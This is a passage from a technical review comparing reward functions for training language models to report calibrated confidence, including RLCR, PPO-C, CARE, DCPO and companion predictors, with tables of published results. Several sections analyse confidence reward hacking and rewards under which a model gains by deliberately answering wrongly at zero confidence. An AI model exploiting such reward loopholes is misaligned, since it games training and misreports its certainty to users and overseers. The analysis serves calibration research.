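| RLCR | 0.040 | 0.040 |
| Underconfidence-4 | 0.081 | 0.049 |
| Brier-log hybrid | 0.130 | 0.047 |

The asymmetry comes from how the steepness function v(q) changes with q. For RLCR, v is constant, so there is no asymmetry. For the hybrid, v(q) = 1/(1 − q), which increases with q, so the expected reward falls faster above p than below it. In the Overconfidence family, v decreases with q, so the expected reward falls faster below p.

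All these rewards except the plain correctness reward are strictly proper, so it isn't obvious why the asymmetry should affect the confidence a model reports. Uncertainty about p itself gives a model no incentive to lean towards the side with the smaller penalty, though Tan and colleagues suggest that a model unsure of its own probability has one. If a model thinks p is equally likely to be 0.5 or 0.9, its overall chance of being right is 0.7, and every strictly proper reward makes 0.7 the best report.

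The asymmetry does matter if the model can't control its stated confidence precisely. Suppose the number it samples is always 0.2 above or below its target, with equal probability. When p = 0.7, the best target under RLCR is still 0.7. Under the hybrid it is 0.6, because the expected penalty for stating 0.9 is so large. Limited training can have a similar effect, which fits another suggestion from Tan and colleagues, that these biases may be useful when optimization is difficult.

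They tested the spectrum on three small models, Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, Qwen3-4B and Gemma 4 E2B, using mathematics problems and HotpotQA. They measured calibration bias as accuracy minus average stated confidence, so a negative value means overconfidence. Models trained with rewards nearer the underconfident end of the spectrum were generally less overconfident. The exception was Qwen3-4B on DeepMath, a collection of difficult mathematics problems, where many responses had an invalid format.

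The biases are relative, so a reward at the underconfident end doesn't necessarily produce an underconfident model. On BigMath, Qwen2.5-3B was most overconfident after training with the plain correctness reward and slightly less so with Overconfidence-1000. It was well calibrated with either RLCR or the hybrid.

The asymmetry itself may not have caused the trend, because the rewards at the overconfident end also have much weaker penalties overall. In the table above, Overconfidence-1000 penalizes overstated confidence about a tenth as much as RLCR does, so it does little to correct a model that starts out overconfident. Comparing it with an RLCR reward that has a tenth of the usual Brier weight would help separate the two effects, because that reward would be equally weak but symmetric.

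### The hybrid's accuracy on DeepMath

The hybrid meets the best-answer condition, so it shouldn't reduce accuracy. On three of the four datasets Tan and colleagues used with Qwen2.5-3B, its final accuracy was within about 2.5 percentage points of that of the plain correctness reward. But on DeepMath, its accuracy on easy questions was 33.1%, compared with 53.1% for the plain reward.

The table below compares several rewards on DeepMath. Its second column gives the lowest possible reward for a wrong answer on the confidence scale used. The logarithmic term in the second row has a weight of 1/ln 202, or about 0.19. It is safe here because the lowest confidence on this scale is 1/202 rather than zero, and a correct answer given with that confidence still earns slightly more than a wrong one.

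| Reward | Lowest reward | Easy | Medium | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness only | 0 | 53.1% | 39.4% | 41.9% |
| Correctness plus small logarithmic term | −1.00 | 53.3% | 40.6% | 42.6% |
| RLCR | −0.99 | 51.1% | 38.0% | 39.8% |
| Underconfidence-1 | −1.24 | 51.9% | 38.8% | 41.1% |
| Underconfidence-4 | −1.66 | 49.5% | 36.1% | 39.1% |
| Brier-log hybrid | −4.31 | 33.1% | 22.6% | 29.2% |

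Tan and colleagues say that accuracies under the safe rewards were largely similar to those under the plain correctness reward. That does not fairly describe the last row, where accuracy fell by 38% on easy questions, 43% on medium ones and 30% on hard ones. Tan and colleagues also trained models on HotpotQA with two unsafe rewards, one with a full-weight logarithmic term and one with a double-weight Brier term. Both led to confidence reward hacking, but there accuracy fell proportionally most on hard questions, so the hybrid's losses on DeepMath look different.

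One possible cause is overconfidence early in training, which can make giving up worthwhile even under a safe reward. An answer with a stated confidence of "100" needs about a 50% chance of being right to earn more than an empty answer under RLCR, but an 81% chance under the hybrid. An overconfident model that solves about half the problems would roughly break even under RLCR but lose 1.7 per question under the hybrid. The extra noise from large penalties could also have disrupted training.

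Neither explanation accounts for the results on HotpotQA with missing paragraphs. The questions there were about as difficult for the model or harder, yet the hybrid's accuracy was only 1.6 to 2.5 points below that of the plain reward. Perhaps the model learned to lower its confidence faster on HotpotQA, where it can see that evidence is missing. This one DeepMath run may also have gone wrong, so the first check would be to repeat it with different random seeds. If the drop persisted, capping the hybrid's stated confidence at about 0.93 would raise its lowest reward to roughly that of Underconfidence-4. If accuracy then recovered, that would suggest the size of the penalty had caused the drop.

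## Confidence rewards that are not proper scores

Some published rewards train stated confidence without a proper score. In several of them, the expected reward rises or falls steadily with the stated number, so a model that is 70% sure does best by saying 100%. Others reward the order of the model's confidences, or add to a Brier term a bonus that shifts the model's best report by a calculable amount. In some experiments, training with these rewards still produces confidences that separate right answers from wrong ones at least as well as training with a proper score does.

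### PPO-M and PPO-C

*Taming Overconfidence in LLMs* (Leng, Huang and colleagues, 2024; ICLR 2025) studies reinforcement learning from human feedback. The reward in this training comes from a reward model, a network that learns to predict which of two responses people prefer, rather than from a grader that decides whether an answer is correct.

Researchers suspected that reward models give higher scores to confident statements. To test this, they made two copies of each response and appended a random confidence from 7 to 10 to one and from 0 to 3 to the other. The reward models consistently scored the more confident copy higher, even when people had rejected the response.

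PPO-M corrects the reward model. It fine-tunes the model on preferred ("chosen") and rejected responses, each with a high and a low confidence attached, using the loss

−ln σ(R(chosen, high) − R(chosen, low)) − ln σ(R(rejected, low) − R(rejected, high)).

R is the reward and σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a value between 0 and 1. The loss is low when high confidence raises the reward of chosen responses and lowers the reward of rejected ones.

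Suppose responses of a certain kind are chosen with probability p, and let d be the extra reward for attaching high confidence to them. The expected loss is −p ln σ(d) − (1 − p) ln σ(−d), which is lowest at d = ln(p/(1 − p)). At p = 0.7, d is about 0.85. Because d is positive whenever p is above 0.5, a language model trained with this reward earns more by stating high confidence in all such cases. The loss contains no comparison between two high confidence levels, so it provides no incentive to state 7 rather than 10.

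PPO-C leaves the reward model alone and changes the calculation. It removes the confidence statement from the response, gets the reward r̂ for what remains, and then uses

r = r̂ + 2(r̂ − m)(q − 0.5),

where m is a running average of past rewards. Each new batch moves m a tenth of the way towards that batch's mean. At q = 1 the response earns 2r̂ − m, at q = 0.5 it earns r̂, and at q = 0 it earns m, however good or bad it is.

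This is a straight line in q, with slope 2(r̂ − m). The best report is therefore 1 if the model expects an above-average reward and 0 if it expects a below-average one. Suppose r̂ is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, and m = 0.6. The best report is then 1 for an answer with a 70% chance of being right and 0 for one with a 50% chance. If m rises above 0.7 as the model improves, the best report for the 70% answer becomes 0.

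Leng and colleagues tested both methods on Llama3-8B and Mistral-7B. These are some of the results for Llama3-8B when it answered without reasoning first:

| Test | Method | Accuracy | AUROC | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CommonsenseQA | PPO | 76.4% | 0.58 | 0.173 |
| CommonsenseQA | PPO-M | 77.1% | 0.56 | 0.121 |
| CommonsenseQA | PPO-C | 77.0% | 0.58 | 0.046 |
| SciQ | PPO | 91.1% | 0.65 | 0.068 |
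| SciQ | PPO-M | 89.8% | 0.61 | 0.027 |
| SciQ | PPO-C | 90.6% | 0.59 | 0.032 |
| TruthfulQA | PPO | 46.5% | 0.54 | 0.425 |
| TruthfulQA | PPO-M | 47.0% | 0.58 | 0.399 |
| TruthfulQA | PPO-C | 44.6% | 0.49 | 0.349 |

ECE fell in every case, but the models' confidence barely became better at separating right answers from wrong ones. PPO-M had a higher AUROC than ordinary PPO on three of the six test sets in this setting and a lower one on the other three.

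PPO-C had a low ECE on SciQ even though the best report under its reward is always 0 or 1. A model that stated only those two values, with PPO-C's accuracy and ECE on that test, would have an AUROC of at least 0.83. PPO-C's AUROC was 0.59, so the model must have stated values in between, probably around 90% most of the time. Training used only 20,480 prompts, and only a quarter of the single-turn ones asked for confidence. It seems to have lowered an inflated average confidence without getting near the reward's optimum.

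Still, unlike proper scores, both methods work without correct answers to check against. They also kept most of PPO's gains in general conversation. On MT-Bench, a test of multi-turn chat, Llama3-8B scored 8.00 after PPO, 8.05 after PPO-M and 7.87 after PPO-C.

### Linear and absolute-error rewards

PPO-C's preference for extremes doesn't come from the reward model. It appears whenever the reward is linear in q and depends on a single right-or-wrong outcome. The most natural example is to replace RLCR's squared error with the absolute error |q − x|. With the correctness reward included, this gives x − |q − x|, which is q for a correct answer and −q for a wrong one. That is the simpler reward that Xu and colleagues compared with SaySelf's. Here are the expected values at p = 0.7:

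| Stated confidence q | −\|q − x\| | x − \|q − x\| | Brier term, −(q − x)² |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | −0.50 | 0.20 | −0.25 |
| 0.7 | −0.42 | 0.28 | **−0.21** |
| 0.9 | −0.34 | 0.36 | −0.25 |
| 1.0 | **−0.30** | **0.40** | −0.30 |

If 70% of a model's answers are correct, raising its stated confidence from 70% to 100% lowers the absolute error by 0.3 on those answers and raises it by 0.3 on the rest, so exaggerating lowers the average error. Under squared error, the penalty for a wrong answer grows faster as stated confidence approaches 100%, and the average error is lowest at 70%. The difference arises because the mean minimizes squared error and the median minimizes absolute error. With correct answers counted as 1 and wrong ones as 0, the mean outcome is 0.7 and the median is 1.

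With the correctness reward included, the absolute-error version still meets the best-answer condition, so the model gains nothing by answering badly on purpose. But this reward doesn't encourage it to state intermediate confidence levels such as 70%.

*REHEARSE* (Fang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) had models play a 50-round confidence game and then put a record of the game in later prompts. It compared a logarithmic rule with a "symmetric linear" rule that, on a four-choice question, gives q − 1/4 for a correct answer and −(q − 1/4) for a wrong one, where q is the stated confidence. The paper calls both rules strictly proper, but the linear rule is not. If p is the probability that the answer is correct, the linear rule's expected score is (2p − 1)(q − 1/4), so whenever p is above 0.5, a model scores best on average by stating the highest allowed confidence.

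The two rules gave similar results, with an average difference in ECE of only 0.011 in favour of the logarithmic one. This is weak evidence about reinforcement learning, because the scores never updated the models' parameters. The models only read the scores in a record that also listed the right answers, their running accuracy and whether they had been overconfident. A model can learn from that other information even if the score is badly designed.

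### Using a group's accuracy as the target

Absolute error works much better when the target is an average over several outcomes instead of a single one. GRPO already samples several answers to each question, so the training code can compare the stated confidence q with a, the share of those answers that were correct. The best report under the penalty |q − a| is still the median of the target, but the target is now near p, the probability of a correct answer, instead of at 0 or 1.

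With eight answers and p = 0.7, the median result is six correct, so the best report is 0.75. With 32 answers, the best report is 22/32, or about 0.69. For a group of G answers, the best report is within 1/G of p. When G = 1, this bound allows any report from 0 to 1. Squared error would make the best report exactly p for any group size.

Averaging also makes the target less noisy. At p = 0.7, the standard deviation is 0.46 for a single outcome and 0.16 for the share correct among eight answers. Every response in the group has the same target, so two responses with the same stated confidence get the same penalty, whether they are right or wrong. The penalty cancels when GRPO compares them, so it can't favour a wrong response over a right one with the same confidence.

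The drawback of using a group's accuracy as the target is that it measures how hard the question is for the model, which may not match how likely a particular answer is to be correct. Suppose the model checks its calculation in half of its attempts at a question, and is right 90% of the time when it does and 40% when it doesn't. Its overall accuracy is 65%. Using the accuracy of a large group of these attempts as the target would train the model to state about 65% after every attempt, for an average squared error of 0.2275. A Brier term on each answer's own outcome would favour stating 90% after checking and 40% otherwise, for an error of 0.165. A group target is therefore better suited to deciding which questions to pass to an expert than to choosing between several answers to the same question.

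### Rewards for ranking and coverage

When a user decides which answers to accept, the order of the confidences matters more than their values. *Cross-Question Reliable Reinforcement Learning* (Rodriguez and Rohrbach, 2026) presents CARE, a reward designed for this use. The paper's main measure is coverage at 5% risk, which is the largest share of answers a user could accept, taking the most confident first, with at most 5% of the accepted answers wrong.

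During training, the method pools the answers to 12 mathematics questions, 32 per question, and finds the confidence threshold τ that gives the highest coverage at a given error limit. A correct answer earns (q − τ)² if its confidence q is above τ and loses that amount if it is below. The signs are reversed for a wrong answer. With τ = 0.5, a correct answer earns 0.04 at 70% confidence and −0.04 at 30%. The method averages this reward over seven error limits from 0 to 25%.

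They argue that rewards like RLCR's push confidence towards 1 for correct answers and 0 for wrong ones, which makes it hard to compare answers. Each update does push confidence this way, but over many similar answers the Brier term's pushes cancel out when the stated confidence is p. The coverage reward has no such balance point. For a fixed threshold, its expected value is (2p − 1) times a quantity that increases with q, so the best report is 1 when p is above 0.5 and 0 when it is below. With τ = 0.5 and p = 0.7, stating 70% earns 0.016 on average and stating 100% earns 0.10.

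Two further bonuses keep the model from stating only 0% and 100%. One rewards confidences in rarely used parts of the scale, and the other rewards numbers that few other answers in the pool share. If too many answers are at 100%, some of them would earn a higher reward at a different confidence.

Suppose one answer has p = 0.9 and another has p = 0.7, and the open places on the scale are 0.95 and 0.75. With τ = 0.5, the total reward is 0.187 if the likelier answer gets the higher number and 0.131 if it gets the lower one. The combined reward is therefore higher for the right order, but which places are open depends on crowding, so a model that is right 90% of the time would still earn a bonus for using low numbers.

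The results for Qwen2.5-7B fit this description:

| Trained on | Tested on | Method | Accuracy | Coverage at 5% risk | AUROC | ECE, rescaled |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | Mathematics | RLCR | 73.1% | 0.8% | 0.68 | 0.087 |
| Mathematics | Mathematics | CARE | 73.1% | 42.4% | 0.84 | 0.125 |
| Mathematics | Other subjects | RLCR | 56.6% | 4.9% | 0.62 | 0.257 |
| Mathematics | Other subjects | CARE | 53.6% | 15.9% | 0.67 | 0.221 |
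| HotpotQA | HotpotQA | RLCR | 86.1% | 34.7% | 0.79 | 0.019 |
| HotpotQA | HotpotQA | CARE | 87.6% | 74.7% | 0.81 | 0.080 |
| HotpotQA | Other subjects | RLCR | 56.2% | 12.3% | 0.68 | 0.274 |
| HotpotQA | Other subjects | CARE | 58.0% | 23.6% | 0.71 | 0.274 |

CARE has a higher AUROC than RLCR in all four settings, but RLCR is better calibrated on the kind of question it trained on. Rodriguez and Rohrbach computed ECE after adjusting every method's confidence with a curve fitted to training examples, because CARE's raw numbers aren't meant to be probabilities.

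The jump in coverage from 0.8% to 42.4% overstates the improvement in ordering. The RLCR model mostly states round numbers such as 0.8 or 0.9, and a user has to accept or reject all answers with the same stated confidence together. If slightly more than 5% of the answers in the top group are wrong, coverage at 5% risk is zero. RLCR with a supervised warm-up had zero coverage at that risk, although Damani and colleagues measured an AUROC of 0.78 for it on the same three mathematics tests. At 10% risk, coverage was 32.9% for RLCR without the warm-up and 52.9% for CARE, and at 30% risk the two were almost equal.

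CARE also kept a small Brier term, and removing it made surprisingly little difference:

| Reward, trained and tested on mathematics | Accuracy | Coverage at 1% | Coverage at 5% | Coverage at 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full CARE | 73.1% | 18.2% | 42.4% | 52.9% |
| Without the Brier term | 73.9% | 3.0% | 40.3% | 55.8% |
| Without the coverage reward | 72.4% | 0.6% | 16.3% | 33.3% |

Without the Brier term, a summary measure of error across all coverage levels improved slightly, from 12.5% to 12.1%, and accuracy on other subjects rose from 53.6% to 56.5%. Rodriguez and Rohrbach conclude that removing the term does little or no harm. The drop in coverage at 1% risk is an exception, but that figure depends on a handful of the most confident answers and may be mostly noise. The comparison also omits ECE, the measure that removing the Brier term should affect most.

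The coverage reward can also encourage deliberate failure, since a wrong answer at zero confidence earns τ². Rodriguez and Rohrbach warn that raising its weight carelessly can teach the model to "give terrible answers with confidence 0". They use weights of 0.5 for correctness, 0.1 for the Brier term and 0.1 for coverage. With these weights, a correct answer at zero confidence earns at least 0.5 − 0.1 − 0.2 = 0.2 more than a wrong one, even if every threshold is close to 1. Doubling the coverage weight would reduce this minimum advantage to zero.

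The method also needs a suitable pool of answers. Coverage at 5% risk on mathematics was zero with only the 32 answers to a single question, and also with a store of 5,000 or 10,000 answers from earlier updates. On a second model, Gemma 4 E2B, CARE improved low-risk coverage on the subjects used in training, but results on other subjects were mixed.

### Bonuses added to a Brier term

A reward can also stop being proper because of something added to a proper score. Hathidara (2026), in *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?*, trained agents that take many steps to finish a task, such as finding and moving objects in a simulated house described in text. At each step, the agent states its confidence that the whole attempt will succeed, and x is 1 if it does. One version of the reward is

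1 − (q − x)² + 0.1 × 4q(1 − q),

plus a format reward. The last term, called a spread term, is largest at q = 0.5 and zero at both ends. Hathidara added it to keep confidence from collapsing onto 0 or 1.

The slope of the expected reward is 2(p − q) + 0.4(1 − 2q), which is zero at

q = (p + 0.2)/1.4.

The best report is 29% of the way from p to 0.5. In general, with Brier weight k and bonus weight w, it is (kp + 2w)/(k + 4w).

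A second version replaces this bonus with 0.1 × 4(q − c)², where c is the average confidence in the group of attempts and the bonus before weighting is capped at 1. It pushes confidence away from the group average, and below the cap the best report is c + (p − c)/0.6, or the nearest end of the scale. The table shows both for a group with an average confidence of 30%:

| Success probability p | Best report, spread term | Best report, distance from group average |
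|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.14 | 0 |
| 0.1 | 0.21 | 0 |
| 0.2 | 0.29 | 0.13 |
| 0.3 | 0.36 | 0.30 |
| 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.63 |
| 0.7 | 0.64 | 0.80 |

The spread term keeps the order of the probabilities, and anyone who knows the formula can recover p as 1.4q − 0.2. The second bonus exaggerates the differences between probabilities, and a reader can't tell apart those that share a best report of 0.

The agents' confidence only partly matched these formulas. On ALFWorld, the household environment, about 5% of all steps belonged to successful attempts. At that rate, the spread-term formula predicts an average confidence of about 0.18, and the trained agent averaged 0.16. In the first three steps, the share was about 19%, and the formula predicts 0.28, but the agent averaged 0.19. With the second bonus, the agent averaged less, at 0.09 over all steps and 0.11 over the first three. Its ECE was correspondingly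 better than with the spread term over all steps (0.05 against 0.12) but worse early on (0.12 against 0.05).

Another of Hathidara's rewards gives successes and failures the same total weight within each group, which can change the optimal report considerably. If two of six attempts succeed, each success counts 1.5 and each failure 0.75, so without any bonus the best report for a one-in-three chance is 50%. The agent's early confidence with this reward still averaged only 0.18, almost the same as with ordinary weights. Part of the reason may be that groups in which every attempt failed push confidence down without any successes to offset them.

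These live runs can't show what a plain Brier term would have done, because every calibration reward included one of the two bonuses and each run used a single random seed. A separate experiment varied the spread term's weight alongside a ranking reward, using recorded attempts at online shopping tasks. AUROC fell from 0.75 without the term to 0.68 at a weight of 0.1, and fell further at higher weights. The same sweep on ALFWorld recordings showed no clear effect.

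### Where improper rewards have helped

If users only need to know which answers to trust first, a reward doesn't have to be proper. CARE's higher AUROC is the best evidence for this. Hathidara also compared six confidence rewards on the recorded shopping tasks:

| Reward | AUROC |
|---|---|
| Spherical (proper) | 0.88 |
| Brier (proper) | 0.86 |
| Ranking | 0.85 |
| Absolute error | 0.84 |
| Logarithmic (proper) | 0.83 |
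| Reward for deciding when to commit | 0.82 |
| No confidence reward | 0.56 |

The margins of error for the six rewards overlap, and repeating the Brier run with other seeds gave values as low as 0.82. This comparison covers only ranking, which may have been fairly easy here. In a related run on the same environment, a predictor using only the step number and output length reached 0.80. The absolute-error result contrasts with SaySelf's, where the equivalent linear reward left AUROC at 0.51 on HotpotQA.

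There is less evidence that models learn faster with improper rewards. A group's accuracy is a less noisy target than a single outcome, which ought to help, but Rodriguez and Rohrbach and Hathidara mostly compare models at the end of training, not how many updates training takes with each reward.

Confidence scores that rank answers well can be converted into probabilities afterwards if labelled examples are available. After rescaling, CARE's average squared error on mathematics was 0.148, better than RLCR's 0.166, even though CARE had the higher ECE. But a curve fitted to one subject may not suit another, and both methods still had an ECE above 0.2 on unfamiliar subjects. Rescaling also can't restore distinctions that the model no longer makes. If a linear reward has taught the model to state 100% both for answers with a 60% chance of being correct and for answers with a 95% chance, rescaling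 will assign them all the same probability.

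## How the training algorithm changes what the reward teaches

A reward can favour honest confidence on average and still train a model to exaggerate. Training computes advantages from the rewards of a few sampled responses, not from the expected reward, and one common way of computing them undoes the effect of a proper score. Training also can't compare confidence levels that the model never writes. And because one advantage usually covers the whole response, the reward for a sensible confidence can reinforce the wrong answer that came before it. Researchers have proposed fixes for all of these problems, and some recent methods no longer train the written number.

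### Dividing by the spread of rewards

The original version of GRPO divides by the standard deviation of a group's rewards. This gives questions a similar influence on training regardless of the scale of their rewards, but it removes information that a proper score depends on.

Suppose a model forecasts an event that has a 70% chance of happening. Two of its four responses state 80% and two state 90%, and the reward is the Brier score. All four responses face the same outcome:

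| Outcome | Score at 80% | Score at 90% | Advantage of stating 90% | The same, after division |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Event happens (70%) | −0.04 | −0.01 | 0.015 | 1 |
| Event doesn't happen (30%) | −0.64 | −0.81 | −0.085 | −1 |
| Average | −0.22 | −0.25 | **−0.015** | **0.4** |

Before the division, stating 90% has a negative average advantage, as it should. The loss when the event doesn't happen is almost six times the gain when it does, and this imbalance is how the Brier score discourages exaggeration. The division makes the gain and the loss equal in size, so the average advantage depends only on how often each outcome occurs, and for 90% it becomes positive. The division has this effect under any proper score when a group contains only two different stated confidences. Training then pushes confidence towards 1 when p is above 0.5 and towards 0 when it is below, as absolute error does.

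In *Uncalibrated Reasoning*, Bereket and Leskovec (2025) trained models to predict chance outcomes, using synthetic data and real biological experiments. GRPO, which divides by the standard deviation of the rewards in each group of responses, made the predictions overconfident. PPO and RLOO gave well-calibrated ones. RLOO compares each response's reward with the average of the others but doesn't divide by the standard deviation. Removing this division from GRPO fixed its calibration, which is strong evidence that the division caused the overconfidence.

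Turtel and colleagues (2025) also removed the division in *Outcome-based Reinforcement Learning to Predict the Future*, when they trained a 14-billion-parameter model on questions from a prediction market. Their main model used a different algorithm, ReMax, which subtracts a baseline without dividing. Their results show that training without the division can produce good forecasts, but they don't measure how much harm the division would have done.

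Dividing by the group's standard deviation still favours extreme confidence when a group can contain both right and wrong answers. Suppose a model has an 80% chance of being right, and four of its eight responses state 80% and four state 90%, regardless of which are right. Under RLCR's reward, if all eight are right, the responses at 90% have an advantage of 0.015, which the division raises to 1. If one is wrong, the rewards vary much more, so the division less than doubles the advantages. Groups with only right answers always favour the higher number, and the division gives these groups far more weight. Averaged over all possible groups, the advantage at 90% is 0.01 lower than at 80% before the division and about 0.34 higher after it. On hard questions, groups with only wrong answers push confidence towards zero in the same way.

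Damani and colleagues left the division out of RLCR, as Tan and colleagues did in all their runs. But several papers that use RLCR as a baseline describe GRPO with the division, including *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence* (Ma, Wen and colleagues, 2026) and *Shared Experience, Separate Learning* (Ni, Bi and colleagues, 2026). If their RLCR baselines were trained that way, they were at a disadvantage. Ma and colleagues report that RLCR's confidence collapsed towards extreme values. Ni and colleagues found more than 99% of its responses to the AMC 2024 problems in the lowest or highest confidence bin. Damani and colleagues' HotpotQA model, by contrast, used the whole scale. The division would explain this difference, but so might the change of model or subject.

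### Numbers the model never tries

Many models start out stating almost nothing but high confidence, and Wang and colleagues call this starting distribution the confidence prior. They show why it is hard to escape. For a given answer, let π(c) be the probability that the model states confidence c, B(c) the expected Brier score for doing so, and B̄ the average of B over all the numbers it might state. The gradient that makes c more likely is

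π(c) × [B(c) − B̄].

The first factor keeps reinforcement small when the model rarely chooses c, even if c is an excellent choice. The second factor measures how much better c is than the model's usual choice.

Suppose an answer has a 30% chance of being right, and the model states 90% confidence in 99 cases out of 100 and 30% in the other. The expected Brier scores are −0.57 for stating 90% and −0.21 for stating 30%. Although 30% scores much better, its gradient is only 0.01 × 0.356 ≈ 0.0036 because the model rarely states it. If the model stated each number half the time, the gradient would be 0.09, about 25 times as large. With eight responses to a question, there is also a 92% chance that all of them state 90%, in which case the update has no other number to compare.

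This formula treats each situation separately. A real model uses the same parameters for every question, so what it learns about confidence on one question can carry over to others. Wang and colleagues' results suggest that some of it does. On their eight mathematics tests, the model trained with RLCR had an average AUROC of 0.82, compared with 0.72 for the untrained model, although their training curves for RLCR show no rise in AUROC.

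In CalibSFT, the fine-tuning stage before reinforcement learning, the model answers each question 50 times. Each response's target confidence is the average of the question's success rate and the response's own score, which is 1 if right and 0 if wrong. If 30 of the 50 responses are right, the success rate is 0.6, so the target is 0.8 for right responses and 0.3 for wrong ones. The targets still average 0.6 across the 50 responses.

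Many questions are so easy or so hard that the responses are all correct or all wrong, which makes 61% of the targets exactly 0 or 1. Wang and colleagues therefore draw the same number of examples for each target value. They train the stated confidence on all responses, but the reasoning and answer only on correct ones, so that the model learns to express doubt about wrong answers without being trained to produce them.

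If the model couldn't tell its right answers from its wrong ones on the question above, imitating those targets would mean stating 80% six times out of ten and 30% otherwise, instead of 60% every time. That is poor reporting, but a useful starting point, because reinforcement learning then has different numbers to compare. The results for Qwen3-8B were:

| Training | Accuracy, mathematics | AUROC, mathematics | ECE, mathematics | AUROC, other subjects | ECE, other subjects |
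|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 59.3% | 0.72 | 0.344 | 0.66 | 0.469 |
| CalibSFT only | 58.5% | 0.80 | 0.142 | 0.61 | 0.255 |
| RLCR only | 65.3% | 0.82 | 0.145 | 0.69 | 0.312 |
| CalibSFT, then RLCR | 67.2% | 0.86 | 0.086 | 0.71 | 0.182 |

On mathematics, fine-tuning alone reduced ECE as much as RLCR did. Outside mathematics, fine-tuning alone made the model worse at telling right answers from wrong ones, while RLCR made it better. Using both gave the best result on every measure in the table. The fine-tuned model's confidence also tracked the difficulty of each test more closely. Across the eight mathematics tests, the correlation between average confidence and accuracy rose from 0.77 to 0.96.

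The other four reinforcement learning methods also had lower ECE after CalibSFT. On mathematics, ECE fell most for C3RL, from 0.281 to 0.144, and least for CoCA, from 0.200 to 0.185.

### One advantage for two decisions

A response contains an answer and a stated confidence in it, and RLCR trains both with a single advantage. Suppose a model gives eight responses to a hard question. Six are wrong at 90% confidence, one is wrong at 10% and one is right at 90%. Their RLCR rewards are −0.81, −0.01 and 0.99 respectively, and the average over all eight responses is −0.485. The wrong response at 10% confidence has an advantage of 0.475, so the update makes its wrong answer more likely, with about a third of the weight given to the right answer.

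Over many samples, such updates average out to the direction that increases the expected reward, so the best-answer condition still holds. But training uses small groups of samples, so the answer and the stated confidence add noise to each other's updates. The update to the answer depends on the confidence that follows it, and the update to the confidence depends on whether the answer was right.

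Ma and colleagues argue that the problem is more fundamental than noise. They prove that the gradients for accuracy and calibration point partly in opposite directions when a model is overconfident and its more confident responses are also more often right. This is because making confident responses rarer would lower the model's average confidence but would also make right answers rarer.

The proof is narrower than this conclusion suggests. It measures calibration by comparing average confidence with accuracy, then treats accuracy as fixed when calculating the gradient. It also doesn't describe RLCR's Brier term, which compares the confidence stated in each response with whether that response is correct. If a model always states 90%, the Brier term is −0.01 for right answers and −0.81 for wrong ones, so it reinforces right answers too. The two gradients agree whenever right answers have the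 better average Brier score, which is normally the case for an overconfident model.

Their method, DCPO, is useful even if the conflict is less general than they claim. The model writes its reasoning and answer, then a marker, then its confidence. The answer's reward is the verdict x. The confidence's reward is minus the absolute difference between the stated number and a target that combines the group's accuracy with the response's own verdict. DCPO calculates a separate advantage from each reward and applies it only to the corresponding part of the response.

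The table compares this with RLCR for the same four responses that illustrated RLCR's advantages earlier. It assumes an equal mixture, so the target is 0.75 for right answers and 0.25 for wrong ones. DCPO's advantages include the division by the standard deviation, which Ma and colleagues apply to each part separately:

| Response | RLCR, whole response | DCPO, answer | DCPO, confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
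| Right at 90% | 0.865 | 1 | 0.78 |
| Right at 20% | 0.235 | 1 | −0.78 |
| Wrong at 20% | −0.165 | −1 | 1.18 |
| Wrong at 90% | −0.935 | −1 | −1.18 |

The benefit is clearest in the third response, where DCPO discourages the wrong answer but reinforces the low confidence, while RLCR discourages both. DCPO also doesn't reward an answer for being easy to judge, so the model has no incentive to answer wrongly on purpose, however much weight the confidence reward has.

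DCPO's confidence reward uses an absolute gap, which isn't a strictly proper score, although Ma and colleagues' theorem about the best report assumes one. Suppose five of eight answers are right and the model can't tell which. If the target is an equal mixture of each answer's correctness and the group's accuracy, it is 0.81 for right answers and 0.31 for wrong ones. Because most answers are right, the best report is 81% every time, even though the chance of being right is 62.5%. With a squared gap, the best report would be 62.5%.

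Ma and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B on DeepScaleR, a collection of about 40,000 mathematics problems, and averaged the results over five tests. DCPO had 60.8% accuracy and an ECE of 0.128. Without the separate advantages, accuracy fell to 57.3% and ECE rose to 0.258. Leaving the individual verdict out of the target raised ECE to 0.209 but barely affected accuracy. Leaving out the group's accuracy instead reduced the model's accuracy to 58.7% and raised ECE slightly, to 0.138.

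Most of RLCR's apparent loss of accuracy could come from the prompt. RLCR's accuracy was 56.5% and the GRPO model's was 60.4%, a gap that has been presented as evidence of a trade-off. But the GRPO model's accuracy fell to 57.4% when its prompt asked for a confidence as well as an answer.

Three later papers also trained Qwen3-8B with both methods on DeepScaleR. They are the ones by Ni and colleagues, by Wang and colleagues, and by Fan, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Verbalized Confidence*. They used different selections of mathematics tests, so the numbers are comparable only within each row:

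| Results from | Accuracy, RLCR | Accuracy, DCPO | ECE, RLCR | ECE, DCPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ma and colleagues | 56.5% | 60.8% | 0.139 | 0.128 |
| Ni and colleagues | 53.9% | 58.8% | 0.105 | 0.139 |
| Fan and colleagues | 68.2% | 72.2% | 0.159 | 0.217 |
| Wang and colleagues | 65.3% | 64.7% | 0.145 | 0.122 |

DCPO was four to five percentage points more accurate than RLCR in three of the four comparisons, but had lower ECE in only two. Separate advantages seem to help accuracy, but there is no consistent evidence that DCPO as a whole calibrates better.

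### Training a companion on the same responses

Ni and colleagues question the use of reinforcement learning to train confidence. Reinforcement learning suits the search for better answers, because nobody knows in advance which reasoning will work. But once the grader has marked a response, the model can learn to predict that mark with ordinary supervised learning.

Ni and colleagues' method, CoCal, trains the language model with plain GRPO and trains a small separate network, the companion, on the same responses. The companion takes as input the language model's internal state at the last token and the average state over the whole response. It has four layers and learns to predict the verdict by minimizing squared error. Because it has its own parameters, it can't affect the answers. The internal states are stored during GRPO, and the companion is trained on them afterwards in their original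 order.

These are their results for Qwen3-8B on the five mathematics tests:

| Method | Accuracy | AUROC | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO, model states its confidence | 60.2% | 0.72 | 0.339 |
| RLCR | 53.9% | 0.86 | 0.105 |
| DCPO | 58.8% | 0.83 | 0.139 |
| GRPO with agreement among ten samples | 63.8% | 0.90 | 0.129 |
| GRPO with a predictor trained on new responses | 63.8% | 0.87 | 0.120 |
| GRPO with a companion | 63.8% | 0.90 | 0.096 |

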